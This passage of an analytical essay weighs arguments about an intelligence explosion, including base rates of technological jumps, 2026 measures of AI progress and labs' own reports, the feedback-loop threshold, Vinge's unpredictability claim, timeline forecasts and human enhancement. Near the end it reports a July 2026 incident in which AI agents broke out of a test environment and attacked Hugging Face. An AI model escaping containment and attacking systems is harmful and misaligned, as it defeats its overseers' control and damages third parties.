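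Many of these jumps depend on what one chooses to measure. The atomic bomb wasn't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same blast. The telegraph cable of 1858 was worth about two thousand years of progress in sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. The researchers found far more jumps in single features of products, such as a building's height, than in overall product performance, where none of the six measures showed a large jump.

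About a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump in their recorded history. On average, a trend had one every thousand years, which implies about a 1% chance in any given decade. Since the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumps, this is an upper bound for technology in general. A jump in AI just as it matches human ability is less likely than a jump at some point in its history, unless there is a special reason to expect one then. The project examined two AI trends: the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and image recognition before and after AlexNet, the neural network that started the current boom in 2012. Neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though the image recognition data from before AlexNet covered only two years.

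Believers in an intelligence explosion do have a special reason to expect one, because none of these technologies could do research on itself. The base rate is a sensible place to start, but it is weak evidence about whether Good's loop works.

A gradual trend can produce a sudden jump. Early aeroplanes flew faster and further each year, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When they crossed in 1919, those years of gains in speed raised the record for the crossing all at once, by about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. An AI that improved steadily could cause a similar jump when it became good enough to work without supervision. Grace points out that somebody watching the trends could have predicted the comparable jump from intercontinental missiles, so a jump doesn't have to be a surprise.

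The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbolic trend then failed, as von Foerster's population curve did. Builders took about forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern* on many measures, and its owners never filled its holds.

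Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one such change. After the 1987 discovery, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin per year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden leap in AI would be a warning of faster progress to come.

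### Nordmann's grandmother

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that technology has been accelerating at all. He compares his own life with his grandmother's. Between the 1880s and the 1960s, she saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the growth of computing and better birth control. He attributes the upturn in productivity after 1750 to the spread of capitalism, which involves markets and the division of labour as well as inventions.

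His list is open to the same complaint as Kurzweil's milestones, because he chose the items himself. The fall in child mortality is better evidence, but even much better medicine could not reduce child deaths by that much again.

Nordmann is more convincing when he objects to applying one field's growth curve to another. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, described one industry that spent heavily to keep to it. Forecasters then applied the same curve to medicine and brain science, where nobody had measured such a trend. In Nordmann's example, people with brain-computer interfaces sent 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and enthusiasts concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. He says they ignored the concentration that users needed to send each bit, a limit the speed figures don't show.

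This is strong criticism of Kurzweil's method. It does much less damage to Good's argument, which doesn't require past progress to have accelerated.

### How fast AI has been improving

Kelly made a similar complaint about AI in 2017. He found no evidence that intelligence was doubling at regular intervals, only that the resources spent on it were. When he asked Kurzweil for some, Kurzweil replied that AI rises by levels, each taking exponentially more effort than the last.

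Cunningham and colleagues give an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so training efficiency doubled about every nine months. Broader ability is harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. The top score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since September 2024 it has climbed steadily, at about 14 points a year.

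The index shows an acceleration in 2024 and a steady trend since, with no jump of the kind AI Impacts looked for. At 14 points a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 140 points, and the entire rise since GPT-4 is only 41. The acceleration also came too early for research done by AI to be a likely cause. Even in February 2025, when Anthropic released its Claude Code programming agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster.

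Whether progress looks steady depends on the scale, as Chalmers warned about any measure of intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that every tenfold increase in computation adds about 15 points to the index. A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the computation developers use, which is close to what Kurzweil told Kelly.

### What the laboratories say about themselves

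Most of the evidence on AI's part in AI research comes from companies that sell the systems, and outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that full self-improvement is not here yet and isn't inevitable. According to Anthropic figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a machine can easily write too many. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in research, its Mythos Preview model beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold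 in six months.

Anthropic published the most direct measure, its R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. The index estimates that the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), published the same month as the index, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

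These two findings can be reconciled. If 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast overall. Claude presumably helps with the remaining work too, so the true figure could be higher, but a company can hand over a quarter of its research and still be far from doubling its pace. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical. In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

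### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to combine such figures into a test. They ask when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that better AI would keep raising the growth rate even if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put it at 1, because both have been growing about threefold a year.
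- The response of ability to algorithms is about 6.5, from the relation between computation and the Epoch index.
- The response of research effort to ability is the percentage by which one more point on the index raises effective research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

The loop accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1, which requires the unknown quantity to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

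They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. They assume that this gain grew from zero over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That works out to about 9% a point, which makes the loop a little more than half as strong as it would need to be. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

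This conclusion could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, which counts every stage of training and finds that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still grew only threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% figure would be enough. But if OpenAI's rapid shift towards AI coding means research effort is growing much faster than threefold, the threshold would rise. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the value of each extra point to increase, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over a year and a half could hide a recent rise.

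Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their numbers are "very loose" and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Participants in the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, agreed that the leading companies already use AI to speed up their research but disagreed about how much faster it would make progress. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding agents and chips also adds friction and repetition. That is plausible and fits Trammell's worry about coordination, but the prediction still needs an estimate of how quickly the losses grow.

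Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote a paper of 28 September 2026 on the possibility of an intelligence explosion with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. According to the magazine Exame, the paper describes tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI could automate research projects that last months. These extrapolations concern what AI will be able to do, and whether progress would then accelerate still depends on the size of the feedback.

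### Acceleration in some fields and not others

Even a loop that passed the test might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes whose resource requirements add up, and AI can improve only the second. Cunningham and colleagues write the total efficiency A as 1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2, where A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. However high A2 rises, A cannot exceed A1, so Amdahl's law applies within the software too. Some components also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, that efficiency can at most double.

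They think a near-term acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, than in AI's abilities generally. Long-standing mathematical problems might then be solved one after another while fields without such quick checks advanced slowly. Much of medicine is among these slower fields, for the reason Kelly gave. Learning to repair or replace human bodies could therefore take years longer than learning to build superhuman machines.

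## Whether anything beyond the transition can be predicted

Someone who calls the singularity unpredictable may mean that nobody can know when it will come, what path will lead to it, or what the world will be like afterwards. These are separate claims. People know that they will die, for example, but seldom know when or of what. In Matthew, Jesus describes what will happen but says that nobody knows the day or the hour. Vinge gave dates for the singularity but said that nobody could see what lay beyond it.

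### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge ran into this problem as a fiction writer. In a passage that opens Yudkowsky's article *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge recalls that he never wrote a planned sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993, Vinge thought science-fiction writers in general had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" and didn't know how to portray the minds beyond it.

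His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can predict what a much smarter mind will do.
2. Once such minds exist, they will shape the future.
3. So nobody can predict the future after they exist.

The second premise is plausible but may be only partly true. In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen remarked that great intelligence need not bring a wish to run other people's lives, since Richard Feynman never ran for president. Superhuman machines might want some niche that people don't occupy. Vinge replied that year, agreeing that people and superhumans could coexist and suggesting that the best minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star. He worried, though, that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind on Earth. If all the superhumans left, much of human life might remain as predictable as it is now.

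### What chess shows

The first premise draws on the Deep Blue argument that only someone who played chess as well as Deep Blue could predict its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that programmers who build a player better than themselves therefore cannot predict its exact moves, at least without a machine's help.

Foreseeing the result is much easier. Chess organisations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If D is the gap between two players' ratings, the stronger player's expected score per game is

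E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A spectator who can't follow the game can still tell from the two players' ratings who will probably win. As the gap between the ratings grows, the weaker player finds it harder to predict the stronger player's moves but easier to predict the result.

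*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and the best you can do is give each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you gave Deep Blue's moves. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but you would still expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because you know that Deep Blue chooses moves that lead towards a win. An odd move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has a strength you missed.

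In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, because you know where your friend wants to go and trust them to get there. A commenter finds nothing strange in this, since a thermostat set to 20°C lets you predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

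Unpredictable actions can have a predictable result, so Vinge's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. But forecasting a superintelligence would be harder than forecasting a chess match. One reason is that chess forecasts can use Elo ratings, which summarise past games, and there is no comparable record for a superintelligence.

A more serious difficulty is that the forecaster has to know the system's goal. Spectators know that Deep Blue's programmers built it to win. A forecaster who is wrong about a system's goal will be wrong about the outcome, and a more capable system will only be more likely to reach the outcome the forecaster didn't expect.

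Chess also has fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't upset the board. But nobody can list everything a superintelligence could do in the wider world.

*Vingean uncertainty* partly addresses the case where the goal is unknown. Someone who found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables could recognise that they were a good way to move electrical power without knowing what the power was for. Almost any large project needs energy and materials, so we can expect a superintelligence with large aims to gather them, but we can't tell from this whether people would survive the process.

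### The 1998 discussion

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's claims. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone interested could then join a two-week debate on the Extropians mailing list. The commentators criticized the claim that superhumans would be unknowable more than any other.

Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of people facing posthumans with goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and so should be able to grasp the general nature of quite different minds, including more capable ones. He thought the future becomes gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than becoming unknowable past a certain point. This is a good reply to the goldfish comparison, but people could understand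 how a mind works in general and still have no idea what it will do. Also, if people need a superhuman to explain a new concept to them, the explanation will come too late to help anyone forecast the transition.

Bostrom objected that calling the singularity unpredictable is a much stronger claim than saying we don't know what will follow it, because it means that nobody *could* know anything about the world afterwards. If that were true, he said, people would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't foresee the effects of anything they did. His objection doesn't show that the claim is false, only that anyone who accepts it must also accept that such efforts are pointless.

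Bostrom also proposed predicting the outcome by listing the values that a superintelligence's builders are likely to choose. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to make the world fit its values, and that its builders would influence those values. This is the airport argument on a larger scale, and it has the same weakness, because it works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged this, and added that someone could know a superintelligence's values and still be unable to calculate what world would best satisfy them, or to imagine living in it.

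In the open debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney discussed the common analogy that compares people facing posthumans to insects facing people. Insects understand nothing about people, but a butterfly avoids large animals, including some people who would have caught it, and lice and cockroaches benefit greatly from living with people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict the few aspects of posthuman behaviour that matter most to them.

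Natural selection made butterflies cautious, but this took a very long time and a great many butterflies died. The dodo evolved without people and did not fear the sailors who landed on Mauritius. People meeting a superintelligence for the first time would be more like the dodo than the butterfly, except that they can think about the meeting beforehand.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and restated his claim to say only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had come to find a tamer picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman is no deeper than a person. It makes decisions using hunches from an enormous amount of unconscious processing, so it seems like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

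In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This is a little unfair, because Vinge had also said that the changes would be harder to understand than earlier ones. But that claim is still too mild to rule out prediction. It is close to Kurzweil's view that people can reason past an event horizon, though with difficulty.

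### Limits that apply to any mind

Nielsen thought that calling something predictable means only that we don't consider every outcome equally likely. By that standard, physics already allows some predictions about a world run by superintelligences, because it rules some outcomes out. If no signal can travel faster than light, no mind on Earth can get an answer from the nearest star in less than about eight years. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the length of the Earth's diameter. For a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, that would feel like about twelve hours, so a planet-sized mind working at that speed would probably behave more like a society than a single thinker.

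Chaos also limits prediction. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round obstacles, where each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times, to the size of the obstacles. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely, which is impossible in practice, would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit, although a superintelligence might still predict averages or build a machine that keeps the ball on a predictable path.

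Vinge had suggested that after the Singularity people might attain any goal that a human can state and objectively measure. He accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions, but warned in another reply that some barriers we consider fixed may be our own misconceptions. Nielsen also admitted that we can learn little from physical limits about how politics or economies would develop.

### The Age of Em

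Hanson later tried to describe the economics of such a world in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers learn to upload human brains before they find another way to build human-level AI, then applies ordinary economics to the uploads, which he calls "ems", short for emulations.

Hanson's main argument is that copying workers would drive down wages. A company that needs another good engineer could copy the best one it has and pay only for the hardware to run the copy. If wages were well above that cost, people would make more copies for profit until wages fell nearly to the cost of the hardware. So Hanson expects most ems to work most of the time for little more than it costs to run them. Because factories could produce workers as fast as they make computers, he expects the whole economy to double about once a month.

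Each step follows from the one before by ordinary economic reasoning, so the book is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that nothing can be predicted. But ems are human minds, many of them running very fast, which makes them "weakly" superhuman in Vinge's terms. Vinge expected prediction to fail for minds that are better in kind. Hanson expects the age of ems to last perhaps a year or two by ordinary clocks, and he says much less about what comes next.

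The book also depends on a forecast that the transition will come through uploaded human brains. Nobody has uploaded one, while other kinds of AI already do some of the work of AI research. Even if Hanson reasoned correctly about a world of uploads, that world may never exist.

### Promising immortality beyond the wall

The claim that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity contradicts the claim that people in it will live forever. If nothing can be known, we can predict neither endless life nor extinction, so the unpredictability is no reason for hope. Kurzweil avoids the contradiction by allowing some foresight, but he then needs evidence for immortality, as he would for any other forecast.

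The promise makes more sense as a conditional one. By the airport argument, if superintelligences want people to live, and physics and biology allow it, people will probably live for a very long time, even though nobody today can say how. But the promise depends on what the superintelligences want, which their intelligence doesn't determine.

Even then, the promise becomes vaguer as the promised life gets longer. Vinge could imagine living for a thousand or even ten thousand years, but thought he would have to become something much greater than he was to live for a million. He didn't object to that, but observed that the goal was "not quite what it might have seemed".

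### The path

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected the path to the singularity to surprise people, and imagined that the first superhuman machine might astonish even its makers, who had thought they were "just tweaking some parameters".

He did try to guess the route. In September 1998, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, he ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. His favourite was a very rapid takeoff in systems spread across many small machines. His second was that there would be no singularity, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that a few companies train in enormous data centres, which isn't much like either possibility.

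Vinge gave better advice about what to watch for. He wrote that he would bet against a singularity if engineers kept building large systems by deterministic methods. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", one was probably on the way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. AlexNet started the boom in neural networks fourteen years later. Vinge is famous for saying that forecasts fail, but this one about the path to a singularity was useful, though neural networks resemble brains only loosely.

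The best-known recent attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story can be worth telling even if it is unlikely. A story with twenty independent details, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of being right in all of them.

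Such a story can be useful even if some of its details are wrong. In a mid-2026 review, the AI Futures Project judged that events had moved at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up well, but the chapter on the middle of the year looked wrong because China's government apparently had not consolidated the country's AI projects. The forecasters were assessing their own work, and the hardest part of the scenario to predict is still ahead. But the record so far is much better than anyone should expect if the path were unknowable.

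### The date

Forecasting the date requires only an estimate of how quickly people are approaching the transition, not a view past it. Early forecasts were poor, beginning with Good's guess of the twentieth century. Vinge named particular years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising that such things would happen within thirty years.

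His window of 2005 to 2030 has only a few years left. If he had thought each year in it equally likely, he would have put about five-sixths of the probability before October 2026. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, are still to come, and he has not pushed them back in two decades.

Recent forecasts define the event they are dating more precisely. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

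In its simplest method for predicting when an automated coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project measures how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them twenty times as fast. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If programmers are already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, it takes 13 months. If they are only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the minimum, it takes 44 months. Disagreement about how much AI speeds up programmers today is therefore enough to move the predicted date by about two and a half years.

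The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about a more demanding milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting. After accounting for the 20% chance that it won't happen by 2100, the experts' median date is in the late 2050s.

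The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its experts also gave a median forecast that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos with 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure.

On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, the July 2026 estimates fell between those of the two groups.

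| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity | 2045 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
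| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050, with the middle half of the probability between 2039 and 2065 |

Some of this spread exists because the forecasts are for different events. Replacing one company's programmers is far easier than outperforming professionals in every office job. None of the 2026 forecasts in the table is for a singularity, which might follow these events quickly, slowly or not at all. The rest of the spread comes from disagreement among forecasters. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that every group of experts had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

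But these forecasters do know something about the date. Someone who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer 2050 to 2500. They are like seismologists, who can't name the day of the next large earthquake but can give useful odds for the next thirty years. Unlike the date of an earthquake, the date of the transition depends partly on what people decide. The AI Futures Project avoids predicting those decisions by assuming that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Vinge thought that competition would defeat any law against building such machines, but even a law that failed to stop them might delay them by several years.

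## Whether augmented humans could keep pace with AI

A delay of several years would give people who hope to go through the transition, and not just watch it, more time to enhance themselves. How much time they would need depends on the kind of enhancement, and advocates of enhancement have very different kinds in mind.

### Fusion, replacement and co-evolution

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce (2020) describes three outcomes. In fusion, people join their minds to AI through brain implants and eventually upload themselves. In replacement, which Pearce associates with Good and Yudkowsky, AI improves itself so quickly that it supplants humans. In co-evolution, people stay biological and use AI to rewrite their own genes and brains.

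Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, predicts that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud and become a million times more intelligent by 2045. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, Kurzweil compares this to the growth of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, two million years ago. "We became humans," he writes, and he expects a similar leap when people gain extra neocortex in the cloud. But the neocortex grew over many generations, and its growth never required attaching new tissue to an adult brain already in use.

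The hardware doesn't exist yet either. Miles's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* reports an earlier talk in which Kurzweil said tiny robots made from DNA strands would make the connection from inside the brain's capillaries. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* objects that the 2024 book calls this method "noninvasive", although it involves injecting billions of robots that nobody has invented. The schedule is also tight. If the first connections come in 2035, a millionfold gain by 2045 requires twenty doublings in ten years, or one every six months.

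Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building pure AI, and he offered two precedents from biology. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued that mutualism, in which different organisms benefit each other, is the great driving force of evolution. Her best-known example is the mitochondrion, which supplies a cell's energy and descends from a free-living bacterium. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith speculated that life began as an adjunct to crystals that could grow and copy themselves.

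Vinge called the precedent "conjectural", and it is less encouraging than he suggests. The mitochondrion survived, but it lost most of its genes and can no longer live outside a cell. In Cairns-Smith's theory, the crystals were no longer involved once the organic molecules could copy themselves without help, so this example is closer to replacement.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better to form one team. Otherwise, humans might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.) He thought the merge had already begun, since phones and search engines were shaping what people did and thought, and he counted close friendship with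 a chatbot as one form of it. That definition is too loose to show that people could keep up with AI, because a person can be very attached to a chatbot without getting any better at the things it does.

The 2017 essay also predicted that the merge would come soon, because computing power and the number of people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and "double exponential functions get away from you fast". The product of two exponentials is just a faster exponential, not a double exponential, since e^(at)·e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t). But if AI does improve that fast, that is a reason to expect people to be left behind.

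Eight years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly". He imagined high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces arriving around 2035, with some people choosing to "plug in" and many living much as before. In a May 2026 post quoted by The Nation (2026), he said OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that humanity would disappear even in the outcome he calls good. How fair this is depends partly on whether people who had merged with AI would still count as human.

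Chalmers sees four options for humans in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation from the machines, living among them as inferiors, or integration, which means becoming superintelligent too. He prefers integration. He doubts that living as inferiors would work, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people. But he thinks people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the machines' speed and capacity in the long run. If he is right, Pearce's co-evolution could only be temporary.

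### Why Pearce expects co-evolution

Pearce's forecast depends on an unusual theory of consciousness. Different parts of the brain process an object's colour, shape and movement, yet people experience a single object. The binding problem is how to explain this. Pearce conjectures that brains combine these features using quantum states that last less than a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and that ordinary digital computers can't do the same. He admits that this is "little more than philosophical hand-waving" until instruments can test it, and that most AI researchers assume otherwise.

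If the conjecture is true, digital machines will never have unified conscious minds and nobody will be able to upload one, which rules out full fusion. Pearce also defines "full-spectrum" superintelligence to include mastery of conscious experience. A machine without experiences can't qualify, so he expects future superintelligences to be our biological descendants, with smart software as their tool.

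This doesn't show that people would keep pace with AI in anything else. Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour, and points out that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Pearce himself notes that Deep Blue didn't need to be conscious to beat humans at chess. A machine without consciousness could still be better than people at research or warfare.

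Pearce replies that a machine would have to follow the world in real time to protect itself, which he thinks requires binding. Otherwise, he argues, somebody could switch it off at the mains. An incident in July 2026 gives some support to both sides. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents did this even though nobody had solved the binding problem, but OpenAI could still shut them down.

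### The argument for crossing together

Kurzweil, Vinge and Altman don't set out a formal argument for joint ascent, but the case for it needs something like these premises:

1. Technology can greatly enhance people.
2. Enhancement can improve as fast as AI does.
3. The human part keeps contributing to the joint system.
4. So humans and AIs cross together.

A weak version of premise 1 is already true. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. But the conclusion follows only if enhanced humans become superhuman at about the same time as the machines.

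A sudden break weakens premise 2 more than the other premises. Suppose engineers need five years to design, test and implant a new generation of brain interface, or only one year if AI helps them. A generation of children takes about 25 years. The table shows how many complete generations of each kind fit into transitions of different lengths.

| Length of the transition | Implants, five years a round | Implants, one year a round | Generations of children |
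|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 years | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 year | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a transition of fifty years, people could correct mistakes in their augmentations and improve on earlier designs, but in one that lasted a month they would have only the augmentations they started with. So if the change is sudden, people are less likely to share in it.

If AI doubles in ability every a years and enhanced people double every h years, AI's lead is multiplied by 2^(t/a − t/h) after t years. With a = 1 and h = 2, the lead grows 32-fold in ten years. In the median case that Davidson and Houlden modelled, AI software doubles about 26 times in one year. People doubling every six months, as in Kurzweil's schedule, would double twice in that year, so AI's lead would grow by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million. That number is only illustrative, because the two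 kinds of doubling don't measure the same thing, but even a very optimistic rate of human improvement is far too slow to keep pace with a fast intelligence explosion.

A good reply to this is that if enhancement means being connected to an AI, the connected person improves whenever the AI does. They don't need a new implant when the company running the AI installs a better model. Kurzweil's neocortex in the cloud would work this way, and it could in principle keep up with any rate of progress.

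The reply defends premise 2 by making the argument rely more on premise 3. In a system a million times as capable as a brain, the brain supplies about a millionth of the capability, unless it can do something the rest of the system can't. A connection therefore lets a person keep pace with AI only if it can carry enough information and the person still has something useful to add.

### How much information a person can use

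Vinge considered direct links to the brain in his 1993 essay. He thought even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick items from menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might allow about a million bits a second, but it would take an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel without giving up an existing one would be much harder. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while an embryo's brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animals.

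His figure for the optic nerve was reasonable. *The restless brain*, a scientific review, also estimates that about a million bits a second leave the retina. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate up to 100 million, based on a million nerve fibres that each fire 50 times a second under strong stimulation and carry about 2 bits each time.

But Zheng and Meister found that people use hardly any of this. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Small differences in how hard a finger hits a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

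Finger speed isn't what limits typists, since people are also slow at taking in information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and in one record solve the competitor inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second. A shuffled pack of cards has about 2^226 possible orders, and a memory champion learned one in 12.74 seconds, or nearly 18 bits a second. Other estimates range from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

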